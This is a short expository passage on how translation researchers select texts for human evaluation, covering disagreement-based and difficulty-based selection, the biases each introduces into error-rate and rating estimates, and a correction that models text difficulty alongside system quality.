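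Translation researchers often select texts for another purpose, ranking systems. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, chose texts for which the systems' metric scores or translations differed most. This method ranked systems as well as random selection did, with about 70% of the human ratings. It leaves out many texts that every system translates well, so the failure rate on the chosen texts can't be used to estimate the rate on ordinary text.

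Favoring difficult texts can cause a similar problem. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) finds that WMT's 2024 test set was too easy for the best systems and proposes selecting harder texts, which should reveal more errors for the same amount of reading. But if raters start with the hardest texts and stop early, a system's average rating will understate its quality. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) warn that this is unfair to systems with fewer ratings, because raters have seen only their hardest texts. To correct for this, they estimate the difficulty of each text along with the quality of each system, then predict the missing ratings so that every system's average covers the same texts.
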